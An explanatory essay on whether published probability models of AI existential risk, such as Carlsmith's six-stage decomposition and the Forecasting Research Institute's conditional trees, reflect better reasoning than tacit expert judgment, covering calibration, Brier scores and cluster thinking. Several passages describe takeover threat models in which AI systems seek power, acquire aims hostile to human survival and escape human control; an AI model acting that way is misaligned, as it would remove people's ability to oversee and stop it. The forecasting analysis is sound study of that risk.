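# Whether explicit quantitative models show better reasoning about AI risk than tacit judgment

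## Explicit models, tacit judgment and how accuracy is scored

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI will kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. Some people estimate this risk by splitting the question into stages, giving each stage a probability and publishing the arithmetic. Others rely on an overall judgment, formed over years of work on the technology or on forecasting, which they cannot or will not turn into a calculation. Whether the published arithmetic is a sign of better reasoning depends on how building a model affects the builder's thinking and on what other people can learn from it.

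In this dispute, an explicit model is a written calculation that derives a forecast from stated inputs. Much of the confusion arises because those inputs may be somebody's judgments as well as measurements.

### Four grades of explicitness

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers were asked how likely it was that progress in AI would eventually lead to human extinction or a similarly "permanent and severe" loss of human power. People have answered this question, or versions that add a deadline or a particular cause, at four levels of explicitness.

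A verbal opinion is the least explicit answer. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superhuman AI, calls the death of everyone on the planet "the most likely outcome" in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Soares's phrase rules out very low probabilities but leaves a wide range open, because the more likely of two outcomes has a probability above 50%, while the most likely of five could have a probability of 25%. Coxon's "could" is equally consistent with probabilities of 1% and 90%.

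A holistic estimate replaces the phrase with a probability, given directly rather than by combining estimates of parts. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that researchers in the 2023 survey also gave single figures. Their 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. People can give such a number with little to support it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, said "Nobody knows how to estimate it" but added that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", in an interview quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

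Percentages are easier to compare than phrases, but a bare percentage gives no more information about how it was reached. Organizers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the survey question and got a mean of 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap between this result and the researchers' to several likely causes, including a self-selected audience, a change in the wording and the two years of AI progress between the surveys. The figures alone are not enough to separate these causes. Kauk asked 241 large language models the original question and got a median of 10%, with a much narrower spread than among the researchers. He thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments, because 18% of the accompanying explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Some of the models may have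 repeated existing estimates.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that Hubinger's 10% "sounds scientific" although no data support it. The complaint about data is fair, but a holistic estimate contains no math to distrust. Some of the people who give one may have worked through a calculation in private, and a survey form records only the figure. The grades therefore describe the reasoning a reader can inspect, which may differ from the reasoning the forecaster used.

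At the next level, the forecaster shows the steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the path to catastrophe into six stages, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5% (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). This method, called multiplicative decomposition, lets a reader who disagrees identify the factor that seems wrong and substitute another.

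Carlsmith nonetheless relies on judgment for all six factors. The 0.65 comes mainly from his subjective forecast of AI progress, which draws on other investigations at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. He says he had not thought very much about the 0.95. He also used judgment to decide where one stage ends and the next begins, choosing chunks that "feel roughly right to me". He relies on it again after multiplying the factors, when he says he would probably add a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe that the stages leave out. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives only the new total, so for the reader the revised figure is again a holistic estimate.

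A model computed from data takes its inputs from records of past events. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on the analysis of frontier AI risk, borrows a simple version from insurance, the compound Poisson process. N is the number of loss events in a period and Z is the size of each loss, so the total loss is Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N. An insurer can estimate both variables from past claims. Human extinction has no such record, so a model computed purely from data cannot answer the survey's question.

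For lesser harms, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) propose an explicit method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, developed most fully for cyberattacks. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. With invented numbers, 100 attackers making 10 attempts each, with a 2% success rate and $500,000 of damage per success, cause an expected $10 million of damage a year. If access to an AI system raises the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to $15 million. Murray and colleagues first estimate each factor without AI, then ask how much a given score on a capability test should raise it. They enter ranges instead of single values, and a computer draws from those ranges repeatedly to produce a spread of possible losses. Experts supply the ranges where data are lacking,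 so the method still depends partly on judgment. Murray and colleagues concede that such models are hard to validate because few harms from AI have been recorded.

More elaborate mathematics does not make a model's inputs more reliable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how outsiders could verify restraint in AI development, fits a system of equations to a scenario in which AI development at full speed carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. A regime of independent risk assessment and government caps lowers this to about 40%. Both percentages are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The paper acknowledges this and states that its numbers are not estimates of catastrophe risk. Even so, it gives some of the fitted model's implied quantities to four significant figures, and anyone who saw them outside the paper could easily mistake them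 for measurements.

A forecast can be explicit by giving a number, by showing its steps, or by letting data determine the answer, and the usual contrast between models and hunches hides these differences. Carlsmith and Hubinger both give a number, unlike Soares, but only Carlsmith shows the steps behind it. Data do not determine the answer for any of the three, and only partly determine it for Murray and colleagues. Evidence for one kind of explicitness may not apply to another. For instance, a finding that formulas fitted to thousands of past cases outperform experts would be weak support for a product of six guesses.

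### What makes a judgment tacit

The idea of tacit judgment goes back to Michael Polanyi, who observed in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that there are "things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may even have a false theory about it. Most people recognize a familiar face at a glance, but any description they could give would fit millions of others. Medical students learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook but need practice with patients before they can identify it.

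Polanyi's explanation is that we rely on many particulars while attending to the whole they form, and that our performance suffers if we switch our attention to the particulars. Analysis can recover some of them, as when a motion study identifies the separate movements in a skill, but he thought it always remained incomplete. He also cited experiments in which subjects saw nonsense syllables, some of which preceded an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked which they were. They misreported the basis for a sound judgment, which is a reason to be cautious about any explanation given after the fact, including a numerical one.

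Tacit judgment is a view drawn from experience whose grounds the holder cannot fully state. It differs from the tacit knowledge Polanyi wrote about because knowledge must be true, while a judgment can be mistaken. Someone who misjudges the risk from AI also gets no correction comparable to a cyclist falling off after a mistake. Declining to state the grounds for a judgment does not make it tacit, so a researcher who keeps a spreadsheet private still has an explicit model.

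Polanyi went further and held that every explicit statement has a tacit component, because someone has to understand it and see how it bears on experience. Carlsmith's calculation fits that description well. He used tacit judgment to choose the stages and estimate each factor, and the calculation fixes how the results combine.

### The chain rule

The combining step follows from a rule of probability. For three events that must all happen,

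P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Each further event adds a factor, which is its probability given all the earlier events. niplav (2024), a pseudonymous blogger, illustrates this with the probability that his wife will bring bread home from the bakery. She must remember to go (0.75), the car must work (0.99), the bakery must be open (0.7) and it must still have bread (0.9). The product is about 0.47, lower than any of the four factors.

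The word "given" means that 0.9 is the chance of finding bread on a day when the bakery is open. Across all days, including closed ones, the chance that bread is on sale is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Someone who used 0.63 instead of 0.9 would count the closed days twice and get about 0.33 for the whole trip.

The chain rule is an identity, so using it cannot introduce an error. A person whose probabilities were all consistent would get the same answer by multiplying the conditional probabilities of the stages as by estimating the final event directly. When the two answers differ, at least one estimate has to change, but the rule can't be used to determine whether the fault lies in a stage or in the direct estimate.

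### Calibration and the Brier score

Deciding which answer to trust requires a measure of accuracy. A single outcome is not enough, because an 80% forecast can be sound even if the event does not happen. Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 80% to each of fifty events, about forty should happen; if only thirty do, the forecaster was overconfident.

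A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. Suppose it rains on nine days of a thirty-day month. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A second forecaster says 70% on ten days, seven of which are wet, and 10% on the other twenty, two of which are wet. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are far more useful because they separate the days when rain is likely from the days when it isn't.

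The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects the difference. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25. In the rainy month, the constant forecaster scores 0.21 and her colleague scores 0.13.

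The score also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely has an expected score of 0.16 if they report 80%. Overstating their confidence by reporting 100% would worsen the expected score to 0.20, as would understating it by reporting 60%.

A verbal opinion has no Brier score. Numerical forecasts are scored the same way whatever method produced them, so on the same question, a 5% estimate from multiplying the probabilities of six stages gets the same score as a 5% hunch. The score is therefore a fair way to compare explicit models with tacit judgment, provided that there are outcomes to score.

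### Improving accuracy and indicating it

The dispute involves two questions, and people often answer one with evidence about the other. The first is whether building a model makes the builder more accurate. The second is whether a published model is evidence that its builder reasons well. A model might be a sign of good reasoning without improving it, if careful people are more inclined to write one and would have been just as accurate without it. Building a model might equally improve accuracy but, if everyone built one, not help an observer judge who reasons well.

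The two questions need different tests. An experimenter can test whether modeling improves accuracy by randomly assigning forecasters either to multiply the probabilities of separate stages or to give a holistic estimate, then comparing their Brier scores. Testing whether a model indicates accuracy requires letting forecasters choose whether to publish one, then checking whether those who do score better than those who do not. Random assignment would remove the self-selection that might make the model informative.

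Observers can check a weather forecaster's record, but there is no such record for forecasts of AI catastrophe. Hubinger's forecast covers a decade and Carlsmith's runs until 2070, and if either catastrophe occurs, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts. If no catastrophe occurs, the result will do little to show whether a forecast was good. A forecast of 5% would score 0.0025 and one of 10% would score 0.01. Even if 5% were exactly right, it would take roughly 300 independent questions of the same kind for the average gap between the two forecasts' scores to reach twice its standard error, and human extinction provides at most one.

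A legislator or grant-maker who has to act before the forecast's outcome is known must judge it by other things, such as the forecaster's record on other subjects, the opinion of colleagues or the quality of the published reasoning. This makes legibility, the ease with which an outsider can inspect the steps that led to a conclusion, appealing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in the Scripps News article that scientific claims must be open to disproof. A staged model partly answers her objection, since its early stages can come true or fail long before the last one. However, Carlsmith warns that he did not state his premises precisely enough for a prediction market to use.

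Forecasting researchers encountered the same ambiguity well before anyone applied these methods to AI. In a 2006 review that niplav quotes, Lawrence and colleagues noted that many proposals for decomposition rested either on "an act of faith" that it improves accuracy or on the fact that it leaves an audit trail, which provides a defensible rationale. They found only a few studies that compared decomposed forecasts with those of a control group that forecast holistically.

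## The case for writing the model down

People who favor explicit models argue that writing out the steps catches mistakes that an overall judgment would hide. They also argue that it lets readers see what a conclusion depends on, which is useful even if the conclusion is no better than a hunch. They do not always distinguish the first argument, which is about accuracy, from the second, which is about communication.

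### Reasoning transparency

In *Reasoning Transparency*, a guide written for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser argues that explicit reasoning helps readers answer the question they bring to any analysis, "How should I update my view in response to this?" He advises writers to open with a summary that links to the supporting sections, mark the most important considerations, and state how confident they are in each major claim and why. A claim can rest on just an intuition or an hour's skimming, as long as the writer says so. Words such as "likely" are often enough to express confidence, but he suggests probabilities where they are worth the effort, partly because readers interpret such words differently.

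A writer can be transparent about their reasoning without a model. In a report on consciousness, Muehlhauser gave the probability that various species are conscious, along with a table of four relevant factors. He told readers that he had produced the probabilities by intuition, not by calculating them from the table, and had filled in the table only after reflecting on what seemed to be influencing him. A spreadsheet that mixes measurements and guesses without labeling them is more explicit than Muehlhauser's report but less transparent.

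Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, hopes for accountability as well. He argues in *The Bayesian Mindset*, on his blog Cold Takes, that if people put probabilities on their predictions, others can see over time who predicts well, and bad analysis will have consequences. This too requires only a probability and an outcome to score it against.

### Consistency and made-up numbers

The first argument that writing a model down improves accuracy is that it can expose contradictions. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 1%. Asked separately, she gives a 10% chance that AI systems will kill a million people by 2050, and a 20% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 if they do. The last two figures imply a chance of extinction of at least 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%, so her estimates are inconsistent, but she may never notice unless she writes them side by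 side.

Skilled forecasters make this mistake too. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked people with excellent forecasting records for estimates of this kind. Many at first gave answers that contradicted one another, and the survey software prompted them to revise. Revision removes the contradiction but improves accuracy only if the forecaster changes the estimate that was wrong.

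Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, makes a bolder claim in his Slate Star Codex post *If It’s Worth Doing, It’s Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013). He uses a well-known puzzle about how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. In the usual version, 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, as do about 95 of the 990 who are healthy. The answer is therefore 8 out of 103, or 7.8%. Alexander reports that most doctors say about 80%.

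Alexander then imagines a doctor who cannot look the figures up. Suppose she guesses that 10% of the women have cancer, ten times the true share. The formula gives her 48%, 40 percentage points too high, while the intuitive answer is 72 points too high. A bad guess put through the right formula still beats intuition here. The example suits Alexander's case because nobody doubts the formula. For AI catastrophe, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that people contest both the structure of the scenarios and the values that go into them.

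More generally, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner recommend the physicist Enrico Fermi's habit of breaking a question into parts in *Superforecasting* (2015), a book about people who predict world events unusually well. Few people know how many piano tuners work in Chicago, but many could guess roughly how many pianos the city has, how often each needs tuning, how long a tuning takes and how many hours a tuner works in a year. Tetlock and Gardner accept that these are still guesses, but argue that splitting the question separates what forecasters know from what they don't, and tends to give an answer closer to the truth than the first number that comes to mind. Psychologists have tested the claim about accuracy in laboratory experiments.

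### Which input matters, and what to do when it changes

A model also helps its builder decide where to spend effort. Carlsmith had thought little about his 0.95 factor, but it can hardly have made his total much too low, since raising it to 1 would lift the total only from 5.1% to 5.4%. Raising either of his two 0.40s to 1 would lift the total to 12.8%, so anyone who suspects that it is too low should look at those first. This can improve accuracy only if the builder then does the extra work. A model also lets readers see what a conclusion rests on. Muehlhauser criticizes one of his own early reports, on carbohydrates and obesity, for not making clear that randomized trials had played the largest role in his conclusions.

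A reader can use the same arithmetic to update the estimate in response to news. Carlsmith's first factor, 0.65, is the chance that the relevant kind of AI becomes feasible by 2070. Someone who thinks recent progress justifies 0.90 can rescale his total to 7.1%. She should also check the other five factors, which may depend on when that AI arrives. For example, AI that arrives in 2030 leaves less time for safety research than AI that arrives in 2065. She has to make those adjustments herself, but the model gives her a list of the estimates to reconsider.

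### Locating a disagreement

Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and another at 32%. They could spend an evening arguing about how soon powerful AI will arrive, only to find that they agree. Instead, each of them splits the question into three stages: companies build AI systems capable of overpowering humanity, those systems acquire aims that conflict with human survival, and people fail to stop them. Their estimates are

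0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.02

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32

The whole sixteenfold gap comes from the third stage, so evidence about the first stage cannot close it. If both people became certain that companies would build such systems, their estimates would rise to 2.5% and 40%, which is still a sixteenfold gap and a wider one in percentage points. Evidence about whether people could detect and shut down a dangerous system might close the gap. If it convinced both people that the third factor was 0.3, both estimates would be 12%.

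People can also disagree about the risk and still reach the same total. A third person might estimate 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4, which also comes to 2%. He thinks dangerous AI is unlikely but would be hard to stop, while the first person thinks it is likely but easy to stop. She has reason to spend heavily on maintaining the means of stopping it, which he may not consider urgent.

This argument is only about communication. All three people could be badly wrong about every stage and still learn what to argue about, as long as they accept the same stages. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests borrowing another person's set of stages and filling in one's own probabilities, since correcting a flawed model is easier than inventing one. The essay adds that people often disagree because they see the world differently, in which case the borrowed stages may not fit.

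Locating a disagreement does not always require numbers. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compares the chains of reasoning that speakers give on each side of debates about AI risk. On extinction, pessimists mostly argue that humans will lose control, for example to a superintelligence whose goals have no place for them. Optimists reply that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, or that AI lacks dangerous drives because people, rather than evolution, design it. Sorting the arguments is enough to show that these two replies belong to the first and second stages of the split above. Probabilities add a measure of how much each dispute contributes to the gap.

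*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) tries to map the whole debate in this way. The project began with a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of some of the main points of contention. Its team then reviewed the literature, consulted experts and built a software model of the hypotheses and how they connect. The model starts with analogies and general beliefs about AI, moves on to how machines might reach high-level intelligence and how fast their abilities might then grow, and ends with ways humans could lose control. It also covers whether training might produce a system with an objective of its own and whether safety research could help. Users can enter probabilities, but the team says it hopes to "enable better discussions and debates about the issues involved".

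### Conditional trees

Multiplicative decomposition lists the events that would have to happen for a catastrophe to occur, while a conditional tree identifies the earlier events that would most change a person's forecast of one. McCaslin and colleagues, at the Forecasting Research Institute, developed the conditional tree method between May 2022 and October 2023. They interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records.

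In each interview of about an hour, the participant first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The participant then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would shift that probability, and said what it would become if they happened. A writing team turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. One expert worried that AI could leave large numbers of people without control of their own lives. Under the finished question, this would count as having happened if, for example, AI systems cut off at least 1% of a country's population from their money for a year or more by 2030.

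A good question needs an answer that would move the forecast and a reasonable chance of getting that answer. The researchers combined the two in a measure called value of information (VOI). If p is the current forecast of extinction, q₁ the forecast if the event happens and q₀ the forecast if it does not, then

VOI = P(event) × D(q₁, p) + P(no event) × D(q₀, p),

where D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. McCaslin and colleagues report VOI as a percentage of the maximum, which is the score of a question whose answer would settle the matter completely. One superforecaster gave the lockout only a 0.5% chance, but said it would raise their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. For that person, the question scored 25% of the maximum.

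After a quick first screening, eight superforecasters rated the shortlisted questions, spending about 20 minutes on each, and 11 experts each rated a few chosen at random. The superforecasters were skeptical of the risk, forecasting 0.25% on average, while the experts averaged 16.8%. The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 tree questions in this comparison scored higher than all ten. Among questions due by 2030, the tree questions were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). This was not a demanding comparison, because nobody chose the popular questions for their bearing on extinction.

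The two groups' ratings of the tree questions, as a percentage of the maximum, point to different sources of concern:

| Event | Skeptical superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel or other basics by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap by 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system for seeking power by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
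| No AI system is both broadly capable and reliably aligned with human aims by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The superforecasters tended to favor questions about concrete harm, while the experts put more weight on whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a similar split, but this is weak confirmation because many of the same people took part in both studies. Each question had four to eight answers, so one person could shift an average a lot. The lockout question's average of 3.55% came mostly from one forecaster who answered 25%.

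Publishing the tree let a reader challenge a single link in it, which a bare forecast of 17% would not have allowed. The experts' answers implied that extinction was more than twice as likely with the lockout as without it. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why, since an alarming incident might push governments into taking the risk seriously. The institute replied that the sample was very small and that the experts might not expect this kind of incident to provoke a useful response. It added that concerned participants in its other study had expected deadlier warning shots to lower the risk.

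VOI measures how much people expect an event to change their minds, not whether they would be right to change them. Building the tree may have changed some minds by itself. Seven of the superforecasters later worked through all sixteen combinations of four events, and two of them gave forecasts of extinction about four times as high as before. McCaslin and colleagues cannot say whether the exercise or the intervening months of AI news caused the change, and nobody knows whether the higher forecasts are better. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series that runs until 2100, lets the public forecast some of the questions.

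### What the advocates concede

Alexander had earlier estimated that life in North Korea is 37% as good as life in the First World, but he says he does not believe that such weights are objectively correct or correspond to any natural category. He cares about how they compare with ordinary intuition, such as the reaction that North Korea sounds awful. On that view, a made-up number deserves trust only to the extent that it improves on the intuition it replaces. The mammogram puzzle shows such an improvement in a case where the right answer is known.

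Muehlhauser says that he has little reason to think his judgments about consciousness are well calibrated, and limited insight into why his brain produced those particular probabilities. He also thinks transparency can take too much effort. His example of thoroughness is a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell with 125 endnotes, and he thinks most analysts should not put in that much work. He advises authors who cannot share much of their reasoning to say so. Open Philanthropy's *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* accepts near-comprehensive explanation as a goal for GiveWell, which exists to advise the public, but rejects it for Open Philanthropy's own grant-making. An organization that values explicit reasoning may therefore have good reasons to leave some of it unpublished.

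McCaslin and colleagues make the most damaging concession for AI risk. Most studies of forecasting by judgment cover two years or less, but their questions mostly ran from 2030 to 2100. They also do not know whether people can accurately forecast one event on the assumption that another has happened. If such long-range forecasts are unreliable, they write, their conditional trees would not provide a useful signal.

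## The case for judgment that is not reduced to a model

Alexander's defense of made-up numbers holds only if the numbers are better than the intuition they replace. Critics of explicit models doubt that the numbers usually are better, but they recommend different alternatives. Some would rather say "probably" than invent a percentage. Others will state a percentage, as Hubinger did, without deriving it from anything. An argument for saying "probably" can count equally against Hubinger's 10% and Carlsmith's 5%.

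### Numbers that do not come from numbers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and later attacked a well-known quantitative forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, argues against invented numbers in Read the Sequences' *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*. He believes that the laws of probability govern all reasoning under uncertainty, but denies that people should therefore make up probabilities and calculate with them. A fielder chasing a fly ball does better to trust her eyes and legs than to work out a probability for each spot where it might land. Her brain represents the uncertainty without words, and any percentages she gave on request might be less accurate than the feeling they were based on.

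Cold Takes points out that the theorems in favor of reasoning with probabilities imply that people should act as if they had consistent probabilities, but don't require anyone to write them down.

Yudkowsky's rule is "Numbers should come from numbers." His example is an argument about the Large Hadron Collider that he heard at a conference. Some people feared that this particle accelerator would destroy the world, and physicists had written papers showing that it was safe. The speaker gave a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 that the papers were wrong, and at least 1 in 1,000 that the collider would destroy the world if they were. Multiplying the two gives at least 1 in a million.

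Yudkowsky accepted the concern that the papers might contain a mistake. He objected to the numbers because they made shaky reasoning seem authoritative and implied that a better physics paper could reduce the danger, even though the speaker could have raised the same doubt about any paper. He would have preferred to debate a general rule of banning physics experiments whenever the safety arguments might be wrong, because people think of more consequences and historical cases when they consider a general rule.

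He admits that his own views on the collider were inconsistent. A lottery machine with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would have alarmed him more than the collider did. Yet he did not think he could make a million statements as secure as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. He left the inconsistency unresolved, comparing a quick fix to scribbling on two maps until they agree.

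Yudkowsky is less hostile to numbers than the essay's examples suggest. He accepts that stating probabilities can expose errors, such as rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone, and he thinks any numerical basis is likely to be better than a vague feeling. The doctor in the mammogram puzzle has such a basis if she knows the test's error rates, but Carlsmith had little for most of his six factors. Hubinger's 10% has no better basis, so the essay offers little support to anyone who distrusts Carlsmith's multiplication but publishes a percentage of their own.

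Refusing to use numbers makes it harder to convey how strongly one believes a claim, as the essay unintentionally shows. Yudkowsky puts a probability of 75% on his suspicion that the conference speaker would have used the same figures whatever the physicists had published. He is presumably joking, but readers learn more about the strength of his suspicion from "75%" than they would have from "probably".

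### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky accepts calculation as an input to a decision but objects to letting one calculation settle it. His *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014) compares two ways of deciding. Sequence thinking means breaking the decision into key questions, making a best guess on each and accepting whatever conclusion follows. Cluster thinking means looking at the decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and weighing their conclusions against one another. A perspective gets less weight the more likely it is to change with further investigation, and an uncertain one can have only limited influence, however extreme its conclusion.

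Suppose a donor is choosing between a charity that vaccinates children and one that does research to make space colonization more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each would save per dollar, then discounts each estimate for its weaknesses. In Karnofsky's illustration, she halves the vaccination estimate twice, leaving a quarter of it. She cuts the research estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, leaving one part in 8,000. The research charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the other's, which is easy to reach when the calculation includes everyone who might ever live in space.

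A cluster thinker with the same facts counts the research charity's calculation in its favor but does not trust it much. She chooses the vaccination charity because its calculation is more reliable, its organization is better, it has more expert support, and similar charities have a good record.

Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, tries to express this as a formula. Each perspective i gives an estimated value eᵢ. The uncertainty uᵢ is the standard deviation of the answers that perspective might give if somebody improved it. In the simplest case, with two independent perspectives and normal distributions, the combined estimate is

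(e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂²) / (1/u₁² + 1/u₂²).

Some invented figures, in lives saved per million dollars, show the two methods parting:

| | Calculation, after discounts | Record of similar charities | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 50 (uncertainty 20) | 30 (uncertainty 20) | 40 |
| Space research | 125 (uncertainty 1,000) | 5 (uncertainty 10) | about 5 |

A donor picks space research over vaccination by 125 to 50 when relying on the calculations alone, but picks vaccination by 40 to 5 when combining the perspectives.

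The formula limits the influence of an extreme claim only if the uncertainty grows with the claim. If the space calculation gave 1.25 million lives and its uncertainty stayed at 1,000, the combined figure would be about 130 and the formula would favor space research. If the uncertainty also rose 10,000-fold, the combined figure would stay at about 5. The choice therefore depends on how much the donor trusts the calculation, which she has to judge for herself.

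Karnofsky's main argument for cluster thinking is that one badly wrong estimate can ruin a conclusion that depends on a chain of them. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, which has ten propositions that Hanson rates at 50% to 80% each. At 80% each, the chance that all ten hold is about 11%. If one of them should have been rated at 1 in 100,000, that chance falls to about 1 in 750,000. Long chains can also make an event look too unlikely, an error that Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Discounting the result for possible mistakes does not reliably fix this, because the person who made the mistakes also chooses the discount. Karnofsky compares this to a drunk man working out whether to jump from a height, who would be safer with a firm rule against doing anything strange.

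Other people's opinions may also contain information that a chain of probabilities lacks. Karnofsky suggests that expert opinion often indicates "which way the arguments I haven't thought of yet will point". On this approach, one would weigh Carlsmith's 5% alongside the survey of AI researchers and the superforecasters' skepticism.

The most serious objection for anyone worried about extinction came from Robert Wiblin, in a comment under the post. He imagined scientists discovering that the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone had thought. A cluster thinker who had already given space colonization the highest score for importance would not change her decision. Wiblin conjectured that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but that its failures come when the most is at stake. Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, made a similar point about an action that might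 cause a nuclear meltdown, when avoiding it would be weird, rude and against company policy. Beckstead argued that these three mild but certain drawbacks should not outweigh the risk of a meltdown. Karnofsky replied to Wiblin that ignoring the discovery could be quite rational, and that he did not think cluster thinking sacrificed the average outcome for the typical one.

Beckstead also found a problem with the formula. Suppose one model estimates a bet's value at 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10, and another estimates it at 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100. The formula gives about 1,089, even though the second model implies that the value is almost certainly far higher. If exactly one model is right, and each is equally likely to be, the expected value is 5,500. The formula suits perspectives that each add some information but works badly for rival theories, which are often involved in disputes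 about AI catastrophe.

Karnofsky claims that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, not that it leads to more accurate beliefs. In his example, a cluster thinker chooses a charity without settling how likely space colonization is. He also thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because it generates new ideas and leads to deeper understanding. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* describes a similar combination of methods. GiveWell continues to build simple best-guess models, but plans to spend more time on perspectives outside them instead of making the models more elaborate.

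### What an expert cannot put into words

A model contains only what its author can put into words. If Polanyi is right that people know things they cannot tell, the evidence a model leaves out may be the best an expert has. An engineer who has trained AI systems for ten years may have a sense of when one is about to behave strangely, built from thousands of small surprises she no longer remembers individually. If she tries to explain her view, she may cite the two or three episodes she does remember. A calculation based on those episodes would be easier to check than her overall impression but would use much less of her experience.

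She could put some of that experience into a model by using judgment to set its inputs, as Carlsmith did. This works less well for evidence that bears on the conclusion but not on any particular stage. Karnofsky says many of his rules of thumb are like this. They lead him to expect that plans of a certain type will tend to go badly, for reasons that are hard to picture in advance, so there is no single step whose probability he should lower. He suspects that intelligent people who give one weak reason for a belief are sometimes weighing many reasons they cannot list.

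*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed studies in which people did not realize that something had influenced their response, and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. If so, an expert cannot be sure that her hunch comes from experience, because she cannot observe its source.

An engineer gets feedback about software failures but none about human extinction. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who studied when to trust expert intuition, regard feedback on the outcomes being judged as essential.

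### Experiments on giving reasons

If the argument is right, people will sometimes judge worse when asked to explain their judgments. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested this on 49 college students with five brands of strawberry jam. According to JoVE, a journal of filmed laboratory methods, the jams had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th of 45 in a *Consumer Reports* test by trained tasters. After tasting the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their major. Both groups then rated the jams. The correlation between the students' ratings and the trained tasters' ranking was 0.55 for those who wrote about their major and 0.11 for those who wrote about the jams.

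In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some first analyzed their reasons, and others rated every course on every attribute. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than a control group's did. Rating every attribute resembles filling in a spreadsheet. Wilson and Schooler propose that analyzing reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria, while rating many attributes makes the options look more alike.

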